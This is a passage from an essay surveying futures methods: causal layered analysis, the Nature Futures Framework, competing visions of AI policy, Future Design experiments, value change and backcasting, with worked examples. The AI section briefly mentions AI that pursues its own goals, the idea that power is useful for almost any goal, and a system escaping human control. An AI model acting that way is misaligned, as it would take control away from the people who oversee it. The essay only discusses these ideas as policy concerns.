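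This helps people see and question premises, but it does not show that the original claim is false. AI could make everyone much richer even if those who predict it have never thought about wells. The four layers also contain no test for choosing between metaphors, and whoever runs the workshop can easily favour one. Greenacre objects that the method treats the world as made up of language, which seems to leave out material things. The amount of land in London stays the same however people talk about abundance. Inayatullah replies that he keeps empirical facts and places them alongside other ways of knowing.

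He concedes that groups may spend so long questioning a problem that they never design a policy. The method is a tool for finding local assumptions, but he says it belongs to a worldview of its own. For example, *Myth in CLA* argues that "myth" does not carry over well into Chinese and proposes two replacements, one for core beliefs and one for heroic myths.

### Three ways of valuing nature

Other researchers have tried to build disagreement about values into scenarios from the start. The Nature Futures Framework came from an expert group of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. Pereira, Davies and colleagues explain in *Developing multiscale and integrative nature–people scenarios using the Nature Futures Framework* (2020) that most global scenarios showed what people do to nature but included little about what would be desirable for it.

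In September 2017 the group brought 73 people from 31 countries to Auckland for a week. Participants chose existing projects that they thought held promise, imagined a world in which these had grown, and wrote seven visions of it. One closed the high seas to fishing and mining. Another gave rivers legal rights. When the organisers showed the visions to other people, many found it hard to tell them apart, so experts spent three days in The Hague looking for what lay beneath them. They found three ways of valuing nature and drew them as the corners of a triangle:

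- *Nature for Nature*: nature has value in itself, whether or not anyone benefits.
- *Nature for Society*: nature is valuable for what people get from it, such as clean water, timber and protection from floods.
- *Nature as Culture*: people are part of nature, and what matters is the relationship, as when a community has cared for a river for generations.

A point inside the triangle stands for a mixture of the three ways of valuing nature. To build a scenario, a team chooses a corner, an edge or a point inside and uses it to describe a desirable state of a particular place. It then lists today's obstacles to that state and works out which actions could overcome them. If the team wants numbers, it chooses an indicator for each way of valuing nature and runs a model.

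*Catalyzing change* (Okayasu, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study in which Dou and colleagues wrote three scenarios for European land use up to 2050. One favoured species conservation, one favoured land that helps to regulate the climate, and one favoured traditional farming landscapes. All three required drastic changes to European land. The researchers used a model to find where the scenarios were compatible and where they conflicted, but did not choose one.

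Haga and colleagues went further in their study of forests and pastures in Japan by looking for Pareto optimal strategies. A strategy is Pareto optimal if no other available strategy does better by one standard without doing worse by another.

| Plan | Nature for Nature | Nature for Society | Nature as Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reserve | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| Flood storage and fish farms | 45 | 85 | 40 |
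| Traditional grazing and reed cutting | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Golf course | 20 | 45 | 25 |

The district can drop the golf course, because the fish farms and the grazing plan both beat it on every score. The other three plans are Pareto optimal. To choose among them, the district has to decide how much each way of valuing nature should count, and the triangle contains no rule for deciding this.

Okayasu and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that had used the framework, 29 of which covered all three ways of valuing nature. They report that seeing a trade-off does not necessarily make the decision easier. Researchers also had trouble measuring Nature as Culture, and some participants could not distinguish it from Nature for Society. What a river means to the people beside it is harder to measure than the number of trees, so a model may give that meaning too little weight even if nobody intends it.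 One group of researchers warned that a framework based on science may already have a Western bias.

The framework is also harder to challenge than its range of values suggests. Pereira and colleagues admit that only people who already care about nature will spend a week imagining good futures for it. No corner of the triangle represents the view of a farmer who wants to drain the wetland to pay off his debts. Seventeen of the 31 studies involved some form of stakeholder input, but experts alone carried out all the quantitative ones. The people who supplied the visions therefore did not help choose the indicators, which can decide how a plan scores.

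### Rival futures for AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev studied three images of the future that compete to influence AI policy, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Andreessen argues in his manifesto for building AI as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised communities.

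| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most | Human survival | Growth and abundance | Justice and shared power |
| Main danger | AI that pursues its own goals | Regulation and stagnation | AI that deepens inequality |
| Who should act | Governments together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities with researchers |
| Remedy | An international "off switch" | More technology | Joint design, or refusal to build |

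Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three images are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This narrows the range of policies that governments consider. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and they think this assumes that officials can know the risks before anyone uses the systems. They admit they cannot say how the images reach policymakers. They also chose the texts themselves, and one text per group is too few to show what everyone in that group believes.

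All three can deny the charge of determinism. A doctor who tells a patient "you will die without this operation" is not saying that death is inevitable. MIRI says that governments can still act, Andreessen explicitly rejects technological determinism, and DAIR insists that people may refuse a technology. Each may be wrong to think that only one remedy will work, but a critic has to examine the remedies to show this.

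The texts differ more in how open they are to challenge. Andreessen often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists", which gives them no way to change his mind. DAIR wants the communities it works with to help formulate the research problem, and to be paid for it. This is a strong form of contestability because people can object before anyone has fixed the question. But two communities may want opposite things from the same system, and including both does not settle which should prevail.

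Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend pragmatism, in which governments watch what AI systems do and adjust the rules as they learn. This suits a program that sorts job applications, because officials can count the applicants it rejects and correct it. MIRI could reply that nobody can correct a policy after humanity is extinct. Pragmatism also assumes that people will survive their mistakes and notice them in time, and its supporters should have to defend that assumption for each kind of system.

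In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attacks predictions about advanced AI more harshly, tracing them to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies. His most useful point is about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which included a failure to reach technological maturity. Grba observes that this definition puts a fair and sustainable world without major technological progress in the same class as a nuclear holocaust. Many people would be happy to live in that world, but they can object only if they notice the definition. In other work, Bostrom defends his position by arguing that permanent stagnation would deprive an enormous number of future people of lives worth living.

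Grba is less fair elsewhere. He says that the computer scientist Stuart Russell assumes in *Human Compatible* that human interests are universal and free of conflict. But part of the book discusses people whose preferences differ and clash, and Russell wants machines to learn what each person prefers. Grba also sees no reason why software would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom and MIRI claim instead that power is a useful means to almost any purpose. It is fair to ask who pays for research on AI risk, but company funding does not make a warning false.

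### On what ground domination is wrong

Critics who say that every standard belongs to some culture have trouble explaining why domination is wrong. If standards apply only where they arose, an empire whose culture admires conquest does nothing wrong by its own standard. The conquered can say that they hate it, but the conquerors have no reason to care.

Some critics of colonialism have seen this danger. According to an essay in Naked Punch, postmodernists emphasized "the Other" so much that the term lost its meaning. If everyone is an Other, it hardly matters that some people want a different future and the chance to make it themselves. Inayatullah also rejects relativism and lists a move towards "global ethics" among the benefits of his method, but he does not derive any particular ethic from the method.

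The school could solve the problem by treating where a standard came from and whether it is right as separate questions. Our way of writing numbers, with a zero, came from India and works just as well in Norway. Similarly, a value that began in one culture may also be a good one for others. The critics would then have shown that claims to universality are *often* false, and people could test each claim individually. That conclusion is compatible with Bell's critical realism.

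The critics also need at least one value they are willing to apply everywhere. A good candidate is that people should have a real say in decisions that shape their lives. Sardar's complaint against Western planners makes sense on this basis, but the same principle applies within cultures. If village elders can demand a say in what planners in the capital decide, the young women of the village can demand a say in what the elders decide. Someone may answer that his tradition leaves such decisions to elders alone, and the critics would then have to say he is wrong. That is a universal moral claim, and it is better to make it openly than to rely on it while denying that such claims exist.

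### How anyone decides

Keeping several futures open can become a way of avoiding a choice, and delay usually favours people who can act without permission. If the district spends ten years considering its three plans for the wetland, the farmer may drain it in the meantime.

Some decisions become easier once people have compared their values. They can drop plans that are worse by every standard, like the golf course. They may also find that they support the same step for different reasons, as sometimes happens in multi-criteria mapping. Pereira and colleagues saw this at a workshop in Egypt, where groups that started from different corners of the triangle all arrived at sustainable consumption. But nearly everyone there came from conservation, so agreement was easier than it would have been if the farmer had taken part.

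Different places can also choose different futures. One district can keep its reed cutters while the next builds fish farms. Liberal pluralists hope for something similar on a larger scale after advanced AI. But separate choices do not work when their effects cross every border. If one country builds an AI system that could escape human control, the others cannot opt out of the danger.

In those cases somebody has to decide, and some people will lose. Contestability doesn't prevent the loss, but it obliges whoever decides to publish their premises, answer objections, and let an independent body reopen the matter if the premises turn out to be false. The chance to reopen a decision is worth less when the decision can't be undone. A council can review the grazing rules on a wetland every five years, but if it wants to flood a valley, it has to hear the objections before it builds the dam.

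## Future people and values that change

When a county holds a hearing on whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, the people who will live beside it in 2100 can't speak, and they may care about different things from the people who do. These are separate problems. Even if the residents of 2100 could attend and explain what they want, the county would still have to decide whether to judge the reservoir by their values or by its own. If values never changed, the county could work out fairly well what its descendants would want, but it might still ignore them because they have no votes.

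### Speaking for people who are not yet born

Future Design, which the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed since the early 2010s, gives future people representatives in present-day discussions. Some participants speak as members of a future generation and negotiate with the others. Saijo (2019), in *Future Design*, recalls that he first called these representatives a "Ministry of the Future" and then learned that the Iroquois of North America had long judged decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

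Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea at Kochi University of Technology. They analysed the choices of 180 students in 12 chains. Each chain had five "generations" of three students, and the generations took turns in the same room. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the chosen sum.

The first generation could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Taking A reduced both sums by 900 yen for the next generation, while taking B left them the same. If all five generations chose B, each would receive 2,700 yen. If they all chose A, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen in turn. Later students saw the earlier choices on a whiteboard but could not reward or punish students who had already left, so no generation had a selfish reason to choose B.

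In seven of the chains, one student in each generation was assigned to negotiate for later groups, although the student's own pay still depended on the present group's choice. The other five chains had no such representative. Groups without a representative chose B in 7 of 25 cases (28 per cent), while groups with one chose it in 21 of 35 (60 per cent).

The representatives also seem to have persuaded the other members of their groups, 54 per cent of whom ended up favouring B, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a representative. A representative made little difference in groups where all three members tended to prefer fair or joint gains, as measured by a questionnaire. Among the remaining groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, while none of the nine without one did.

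The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had done. But the difference remains when whole chains are compared. In every chain with representatives, at least two groups chose B, while in three of the five chains without them, at most one group did. Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have argued for the future because they thought their professors expected it. The students could also see the next "generation" sitting in the waiting room, whereas nobody today can see the people of 2100.

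The same procedure failed in Dhaka, where about 30 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option with or without a representative (Saijo 2025, *Future design*). Researchers then had all three members imagine that they were the next generation and say what they would want the current one to choose. The members chose again in their own role and took a majority vote if the two answers differed. Over 80 per cent of groups then chose the sustainable option. In Nepal, researchers instead left later generations a record of earlier generations' reasons, and the share rose from 64 to 85 per cent. Other methods did not work in the laboratory, including giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children.

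Timilsina, Kotani and Nakagawa (2020), in *Exploring the possibility of linking and incorporating Future Design in Backcasting*, conclude that Future Design works across countries and cultures. The Dhaka result supports the weaker claim that researchers can find a version that works in a given place if they keep adjusting the procedure. Most of these experiments also come from the group of researchers who developed the method.

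Imagining future people may not be enough to change what people do. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter from an unnamed future person, or an AI-written letter in the name of their own future child. Both letters increased the parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. This is a reason to measure what participants do as well as what they feel. It does not refute Future Design, because reading a letter is less demanding than arguing a case to people who disagree.

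### The trials in Yahaba

In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba had to write a vision for 2060 at the national government's request. For six months, some residents discussed the future as themselves, while others wore happi coats (festival jackets) and imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. According to Saijo, the first group kept returning to present problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes, while the second was more inventive. It proposed, for example, turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, who had climbed it before writing *Night on the Galactic Railroad*.

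The same residents later discussed the town's water supply and proposed raising their own water rates, which the town did. This is better evidence than the nature park, because the proposal cost the residents money. But people who have spent months discussing their town's future might accept higher rates even if nobody had worn a coat. The mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018, and other Japanese towns and companies have since used the method.

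Saijo says that negotiations between a group representing the present and a group representing the future often end in deadlock, and that people reconcile the two views better when each person takes both roles. In early 2017, 26 Yahaba residents discussed public buildings and housing first as themselves, then as people of 2050, and finally from whichever standpoint they preferred. The organisers had written to 1,000 residents and taken the first 26 who accepted, so the participants were probably unusually interested in the town.

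### What a representative can know

Everyone in the laboratory game knew that the next group would prefer more yen, so the experiment tested whether people will make a sacrifice for an interest they already understand, not whether they can discover what future people want. Role-play suits subjects like water pipes, since people in 2050 will almost certainly want clean water. It is much less reliable for working out how they will want to live or what they will think is wrong.

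Jae argues in *Rethinking Future Generations* that people who play the part of a future generation tend to give it their own opinions. In 1993 the futurist Allen Tough invented five people living on four continents several decades in the future, and wrote a letter to the present on their behalf. They asked for a healthy environment and the elimination of nuclear and biological weapons, which were also common hopes in 1993. The requests may well be right, but attributing them to imagined people adds no evidence for them.

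People can also appeal to future generations to support a bad cause. In 1947 John Gibson, a Canadian member of parliament, spoke in favour of repealing a law that restricted Chinese immigration, but warned of a "solemn responsibility toward the generations that come after us" to keep Canada white. Many Canadians in those later generations find this repugnant, but Gibson would probably have said the same thing if he had put on a happi coat and spoken as a Canadian of today.

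Organisers could reduce this danger by asking representatives what evidence they have for each supposed wish, and by having some of them speak for futures whose values other participants dislike. The organisers would still be choosing among living people's guesses. *Defining Future Generations* quotes the futurist Serra del Pino's view that such questions are "too important to be left only to futurists".

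### A map of possible values

In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher calls for researchers to study systematically how values could change. He complains that writers on the future often imagine enormous changes in technology while assuming that people will go on valuing much the same things. He names the proposed field axiological futurism, after axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. It would cover both how values are likely to change, which is the descriptive part, and how they should change, which is the normative part.

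On Danaher's account, a value system specifies four things:

- what is good and what is bad
- which beings count morally
- how these goods and beings rank against one another
- what attitude to take to the goods, such as maximising them or protecting them

Every possible combination is a point in what he calls "axiological possibility space". A society moves through this space when it adds or drops a good, counts more or fewer beings, or changes the ranking. When slave-owning societies abolished slavery, for instance, they either began to count more people or stopped ranking some people below others.

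Researchers can map part of the space of possible values by choosing a few dimensions, such as freedom, equality and well-being, and placing each society according to how highly it values each one. Some positions may be impossible in practice, because a society may not be able to maximise both freedom and equality. Researchers then use history, comparisons between cultures and psychological experiments to look for what moves societies from one position to another. Danaher draws on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a society's values depend on how it gets its energy. Foragers shared food because their supply was precarious, while farming societies, which depended on heavy manual labour, came to justify inequality.

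Danaher's own map replaces energy with intelligence, the capacity to solve problems. It is a triangle whose corners are societies that rely mainly on individuals, groups or machines to solve problems. The first kind of society values freedom and personal responsibility, and the second values solidarity and common ownership. In the third, machines do the important thinking, and people value leisure, play and abundance. Danaher admits that the model is too simple and depends on a single technological cause. Like the Nature Futures triangle, it has no rule for choosing between corners, and he leaves the moral defence of each corner to later work.

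He also considers whether machines might come to count morally, an idea that some philosophers reject and others are open to. In his model, humans remain the main beings who count, because he finds this more feasible, technically and politically, in the short to medium term. That is a sensible reason for a forecast, but it does not settle whether any machine has interests. Anyone doing the normative form of the study would have to answer that question separately.

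### Which changes are worth planning for

There are far too many possible value systems to plan for all of them. Danaher gives a silly example in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) proposes a stricter test than possibility. A change is realistic if it fits what we know and also has some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching system fails this test because nobody can say how a society would come to adopt it.

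Precedents show that values can appear and disappear. English people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century, and hardly any do now. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of that century. For this reason, Hopster distrusts fixed lists of goods, including the one Danaher uses to limit the space of possible values. Planners who relied only on precedents would miss every change that happens for the first time, so they also need to look for mechanisms that could change values.

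New technology is one such mechanism. Boenink argues in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* that existing methods of assessing technology overlook how morals change. A project of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, similarly objects to scenarios that treat moral beliefs as unaffected by technology. *Exploring techno-moral change* offers an alternative that starts from arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears, using an imaginary obesity pill as its example. A scenario of this kind might begin with critics calling the pill an excuse for laziness and doctors answering that nobody says this about pills for high blood pressure. Twenty years later, most people who want the pill take it, and employers have begun to treat obesity as a choice. A study of only the pill's medical effects would miss this new form of blame.

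Technologies have affected morals in several ways. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel examine the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and the concept of brain death, and argue that new technologies disrupt morality partly by making people unsure what is right. Sometimes people discover what an old value requires. *Value Change and Technological Design* recounts that when a few people began wearing Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, others felt that their privacy had been invaded even when the device was collecting no information. People may also articulate a new value. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, van de Poel (2022) gives the example of "explainability", which people began to ask for because they could not see how machine-learning systems reached their results.

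Even the realistic changes may be too numerous to plan for. Hopster therefore advises designers to start with the changes that would make their design harmful, and then ask which of these are realistic. He takes this approach from debates about climate risk. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, judged a collapse of the Atlantic Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely, but a collapse would do so much harm that planners should still consider it.

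Suppose a city wants cameras that recognise faces so that the police can find lost children. The cameras would become dangerous if a later government regarded a religious minority as shameful, as many governments have in the past. The city could have the system delete its images every night and make the cameras easy to remove.

This advice is useful, but it relies on present values to identify the harm. In 1947, Gibson would have ranked a multiracial Canada as the top risk.

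### A future that approves of itself

The people who now live in the valley love its village and chapel. If the county floods the valley, their great-grandchildren may grow up sailing on the lake and be horrified by any proposal to drain it. If the county doesn't, they may love the village instead. They will probably approve of either choice because they will have grown up with its result, so their approval can't help the county choose.

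Issues in Science and Technology's *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario* suggests asking how people in different futures would look back on today's choices and values. The question can reveal unexamined assumptions, but it doesn't settle which future to choose, because people in each future would reach their own judgment.

Judging by present values avoids this circle but can preserve present mistakes. For a long time, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior. If they had been able to make their values permanent, they would have preserved that belief. People today probably hold some mistaken values too, without knowing which ones.

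Judging by future values is more dangerous when somebody shapes those values on purpose. George Orwell's novel *1984* ends with its hero loving Big Brother, the leader whose servants have tortured him. A satisfaction survey in that country might show no problem. A government that wants contented citizens can improve their lives or, perhaps at less expense, teach them to expect less.

Giving both sets of values some weight does not solve the problem. Suppose a future of manipulated contentment scores 95 out of 100 by its own people's values and 10 by ours, while a free but quarrelsome future scores 40 by its own people's values and 60 by ours. The manipulated future has the higher average, 52.5 to 50, because its rulers could raise one of the two scores directly.

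### Values held after free reflection

One answer is to count only the values that people would keep if they understood how they had come to hold them, knew the relevant facts, and could hear the other side without fear. Orwell's hero would fail this test. The sailors on the lake would probably pass, because they could look at photographs of the drowned village, read the county's reasons and still love the lake. But so would the villagers in the other future. The test can therefore rule out values produced by manipulation, but it can't settle whether the county should build its dam.

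It is also hard to say which influences make reflection unfree, since everyone's values are shaped by the people who raised them. Danaher notes that people have changed their morals because they admired someone or were afraid of staying the same, as well as because of arguments. If only changes prompted by arguments counted as free, some of what we now call moral progress would not qualify. Future Design also tries to change what people want, and in Yahaba it used festival coats to do this. It differed from propaganda because the residents knew its purpose, could take the coats off and heard opposing views.

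The county can check whether a plan would leave schools, newspapers and opponents free to criticise it, even though nobody can test what people who do not exist yet would conclude on reflection. Some writers on advanced AI go further and want humanity to reflect for a long period before making its largest decisions.

### Values common to many standpoints

Planners could also look for things that people with very different values would all want. Bell looked for values that existing cultures share, and Danaher's map would let planners add value systems that do not exist yet. For example, societies at all three corners of his triangle need drinking water, whether or not they value old chapels. This is a good reason to secure the water supply first, and the county might be able to do that by repairing leaks, without flooding anything.

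Which values make the list depends on whose standpoints the planners include. If they include the rulers in *1984*, free speech is left off because those rulers do not want it. If they exclude the rulers, they need a reason, and the obvious one is that the rulers' values would not survive free reflection. Wide agreement can still be wrong, and the list will omit any value that hardly anyone has thought of yet, as was once true of sustainability.

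### Keeping choices reversible

If nobody can be sure whose values are right, it makes sense to leave room for correction. An advantage of this answer is that reversibility is partly a question of fact. Engineers can estimate, for example, what it would cost to remove a dam and how long the valley would take to recover. Hopster applies the same idea to technology by recommending adaptable designs, but a new technology is easy to change while people know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, it has often become hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. A later version adds that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may also have changed the values by which they judge it.

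Reversible choices can be expensive. A small weir is easier to remove than a dam but may not hold enough water for a drought.

Some options should also stay closed. A constitution that makes it very hard to bring back slavery limits what future people can choose, and few of us would weaken it to give them more choice. Whoever decides which options to close has to rely on values held now.

A more serious difficulty is that the option to reverse a choice helps only people who want to reverse it. The cameras in Orwell's state might be easy to switch off, but citizens who love Big Brother will leave them on. Besides adaptable equipment, people therefore need records that the government cannot rewrite, contact with others who live differently, and the freedom to say that something has gone wrong.

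A county could account for this by requiring stronger reasons for choices that are harder to undo. It could let present residents decide on bus routes, which it can change next year, but require reasons for a dam that people with quite different values would accept. The county should reject a plan that would control what the next generation may read or say, even if that generation would probably be content, because the plan itself would have produced the contentment.

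## Working back from a desired future

Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead to it from the present. A county that has chosen a future can use it to find out whether it can get there and what to do first. Suppose the county wants no home to burn gas or oil for heating in 2050. A forecaster would extend the current trend in boiler purchases and might conclude that half the homes will still burn gas in 2050. People who use backcasting ask what must have happened by 2040, by 2030 and by next year for the county to reach its goal. If a gas boiler lasts 15 years, for example, households have to stop buying them by 2035.

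Ordinary planners also have goals, but they expect to reach them within existing arrangements. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) describe a version of the method in which researchers check early on whether the goal seems reachable without structural change, and recommend ordinary planning if it does. A county that wants new boilers in its 12 schools needs a budget and a contractor. To end gas use in all its homes, it also needs hundreds of trained workers, a stronger electricity grid and different building rules, and it can hardly know what to do this year without some picture of how these fit together.

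The method comes from energy research in the 1970s, when many forecasters assumed demand would rise and asked how to supply it. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins wrote of "backward-looking analysis" in 1977, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. Kishita and colleagues count 753 papers on backcasting from 1973 to 2022, on subjects including transport, food, water and cities. Some researchers now use it in workshops about AI.

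### Robinson's six steps

Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for studying changes over 20 to 100 years. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, summarises Robinson's procedure in six steps. With invented figures for the county's heating, they might go as follows:

1. The analysts determine the purpose of the study, which is to advise the county on which heating systems and training courses to pay for.
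2. They specify goals, constraints and targets. The goal is that no home burns gas or oil in 2050, and one constraint is that poor households pay no more for heat than they do now.
3. They describe the present system and its flows of energy and materials. The county has 20,000 homes, most of which burn gas.
4. They specify the exogenous variables, which affect the outcome but lie outside the county's control. They assume that there will be 24,000 homes in 2050 and choose a range of electricity prices.
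5. They construct a scenario. In 2050 every home has an electric heat pump, which draws warmth from the air outside. To fit 24,000 pumps between 2030 and 2050, workers have to install 1,200 a year. If one crew can fit 40 a year, the county needs 30 crews, and if training takes three years, the first students have to enrol in 2027.
6. They analyse the scenario's effects on the economy, society and the environment, such as household bills and noise.

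The goal of "no gas by 2050" doesn't require anyone to act this year, so the county works back from it to steps that do, such as opening a course for heating engineers in 2027. The county can also tell early if the plan is failing, because having only ten crews in 2031 would mean it is already behind.

Although the backward step gives the method its name, Quist finds it the least developed part. Researchers often list what has to change without saying who has to change it. *Backcasting* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, addresses this by asking, for each group in society, whether its values, premises or resources would have to change. Its example is a future with higher minimum pay and shorter working hours, which private individuals would probably welcome and businesses would probably oppose. In the county, landlords might be the obstacle, because they would pay for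 the heat pumps while their tenants got the lower bills.

Robinson also pointed out that people can work back from a future they want to avoid. The county could imagine that in 2050 many old people are cold because they can't afford electricity, and ask which decisions would have led to this.

### When the desired future turns out to be infeasible

Suppose each heat pump draws 4 kilowatts on the coldest evening of the year. The county's 24,000 pumps would then need 96 megawatts, but the grid can spare only 72 for heating. The scenario is physically impossible as it stands, so in Robinson's procedure the analysts go back and construct another. They have several options:

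- Insulate the homes better, so that each pump draws only 3 kilowatts and the total falls to 72 megawatts.
- Connect 6,000 homes to a shared network that takes heat from the river. The other 18,000 pumps also need 72 megawatts (the network's own pumps would have to run on stored power).
- Build a stronger grid, and let everyone's bills rise to pay for it.
- Let people keep a gas boiler for the coldest days, or move the goal to 2060.

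If the county chooses insulation or a heat network, it changes only how it reaches its goal. If it strengthens the grid, it may break its promise of cheap heat for poor households, and if it keeps some gas boilers, it gives up part of its aim to end gas use. If the analysts choose between these aims while adjusting their model, and mention the choice only in an appendix, they have revised the county's goal without asking anyone.

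Other plans are judged infeasible for weaker reasons than the capacity of a grid. For example, officials may call a plan impossible because they believe voters would reject it. Quist cites the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg's warning that people's ideas of what is possible or reasonable can be a major obstacle to change. Analysts should therefore say whether a limit comes from physics, cost or present opinion, since opinion, unlike physics, may change by 2050.

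### When the method fits

In 1996 Dreborg described the problems for which he thought backcasting especially useful:

- The problem is complex and persistent.
- It calls for major change.
- Dominant trends are part of the problem.
- Markets deal poorly with its externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction.
- There is enough time to develop radically different solutions.

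Home heating fits this description because people who buy gas boilers don't pay for the damage their emissions do, and a forecast that extends present sales assumes the damage will continue. A school bus timetable doesn't fit, because the county can change it next month and see what happens.

These conditions already involve values, because someone who sees nothing wrong with gas heating won't regard the sales trend as a problem. They also require time, and Robinson's minimum of 20 years may be more than anyone has to prepare for advanced AI. Dreborg explains well why forecasts mislead in such cases, but doesn't thereby show that backcasting does better.

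Höjer and Mattsson, also Swedish researchers, recommended comparing the desired future with the most reliable forecasts and using backcasting only if the forecasts fall short of it. They also wanted researchers to use models and ordinary forecasting tools to check whether each path to that future was physically and socially possible.

### Who chooses the desired future

In Robinson's 1990 procedure, the criteria for a desirable future come from outside the analysis, and he did not specify who should set them. The early energy studies were mostly written for governments. This changed in the early 1990s, when a Dutch government programme for Sustainable Technology Development brought companies, research bodies, officials and public interest groups into backcasting projects. The organisers wanted the participants' knowledge and needed their money and cooperation to carry out any plan.

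Quist's own framework reflects this change. Participants explore the problem, develop a vision, work back from it, draw up an agenda for action, and then try to get organisations to adopt it. The last two steps are meant to prompt action, whereas Robinson's method ended by analysing impacts.

Robinson also changed his approach. In what he called second-generation backcasting, residents of the Georgia Basin in western Canada used a computer model to build futures for their region. They saw the consequences of their choices and could revise those choices until the result suited them better. When residents, rather than an expert, discover that a future is infeasible, they may learn something about what they want as well as about the region.

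Participants often choose within limits that someone else has set. Before the Dutch projects started, senior people at ministries and some leading companies had approved a horizon of 40 years and an aim known as "factor 20", which meant meeting people's needs with a twentieth of the environmental damage per unit of consumption. One way to arrive at such a figure is to write

> total damage = consumption × damage per unit of consumption

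If consumption grows tenfold and total damage has to halve, damage per unit of consumption has to fall to a twentieth. Someone who thought people in rich countries should simply consume less might have wanted to dispute the growth in consumption, but that is harder once the organisers have fixed the factor of twenty.

Objections can also come too late to change the goal. In a guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), a backcasting workshop starts from a desired future already developed with other tools. That future might come from a policy Delphi or from citizens' visions like those in CIVISTI, but whoever supplies it has made the most important choice before the workshop begins. Inviting more people does not guarantee them a say in that choice. *Participatory approaches to climate adaptation, resilience, and mitigation*, a review of 187 articles, finds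 that most participatory approaches sustain imbalances of power and exclude marginalised groups.

### Ten criteria for a vision

A vision can be as short as "a world without hunger", an example from Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*. Hardly anyone disagrees with that vision, but it is difficult to work back from. Iwaniec's *Crafting Sustainability Visions* (2013) sets out ten criteria for a good vision, which he and Arnim Wiek drew from earlier studies. Suppose a town adopts this vision: "By 2050 every family will have a house with a large garden, a short walk to work and unspoilt countryside close by."

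| Criterion | What it requires | How the town's sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| Visionary | A desirable future, with some surprise and ambition | Desirable to many people, but hardly surprising |
| Sustainable | Agreement with principles such as fairness to later generations | No mention of energy, water or later generations |
| Systemic | Links between the parts | Three separate wishes |
| Coherent | Goals that are compatible | Gardens, short walks and countryside compete for land |
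| Plausible | Evidence from the past, from elsewhere or from a trial | No example of a town that has managed it |
| Tangible | Clear and detailed goals | No figures for "large", "short" or "close" |
| Relevant | People with roles and responsibilities | Nobody responsible for building or paying |
| Nuanced | Priorities among the goals | No order of priority |
| Motivational | Inspiration to act | Pleasant to read, but no task for the reader |
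| Shared | Enough agreement among those concerned | Unknown, and people who like flats may object |

The conflict between the three wishes is easy to miss while the sentence is vague. Suppose that a house with a large garden needs a plot of 500 square metres, that a short walk is at most 1.5 kilometres, and that the jobs are in the town centre. The land within 1.5 kilometres of the centre covers about 707 hectares, which is enough for some 14,000 plots, even if nobody builds a road, a school or an office. The town has 18,000 families, so they can't all have what the vision promises.

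The town could shrink the gardens, move some jobs to the outskirts or let some families live in flats. Iwaniec thinks a coherent vision can specify which neighbourhoods should stay spread out and which should become denser, as long as it explains how they fit together. The council then has to decide which of its three wishes to compromise on first, which is what Iwaniec means by "nuanced".

Some of the criteria conflict. A few writers consider a realistic vision self-contradictory, since visions are supposed to go beyond what people think realistic. Iwaniec follows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who looked for ambitious ideas that had worked somewhere, such as residents helping to set the city budget in Porto Alegre or the worker-owned companies of the Basque Country. Looking for precedents is a sensible protection against fantasy, but it favours futures that somebody has already tried.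 In 1850, campaigners for women's suffrage could not have pointed to any country where women voted on equal terms with men.

Iwaniec puts the criteria into three groups. "Visionary" and "sustainable" concern what is desirable. "Systemic", "coherent", "plausible" and "tangible" concern how well the vision is constructed, and the other four concern whether it will lead to change. So eight of the ten are about form or usefulness, not whether the content is good. A town that wanted to keep out all foreigners could write a detailed, consistent and popular plan to do it. Many of its residents would find that future desirable, which leaves only "sustainable" to rule it out. Iwaniec bases that criterion on principles from other writers, such as a sufficient livelihood for everyone. The ten criteria are therefore good for finding defects in how a goal is stated, but people still have to argue separately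 for the values behind it.

Even a vision that meets all ten may not lead anyone to act, since Iwaniec concedes that research on this is still inconclusive.

### Three Dutch projects, seven to ten years later

For *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist used interviews and documents to find out what had become of three projects on food and land seven to ten years after they ended. All three had brought together participants from several parts of society, developed one or more visions and proposed next steps.

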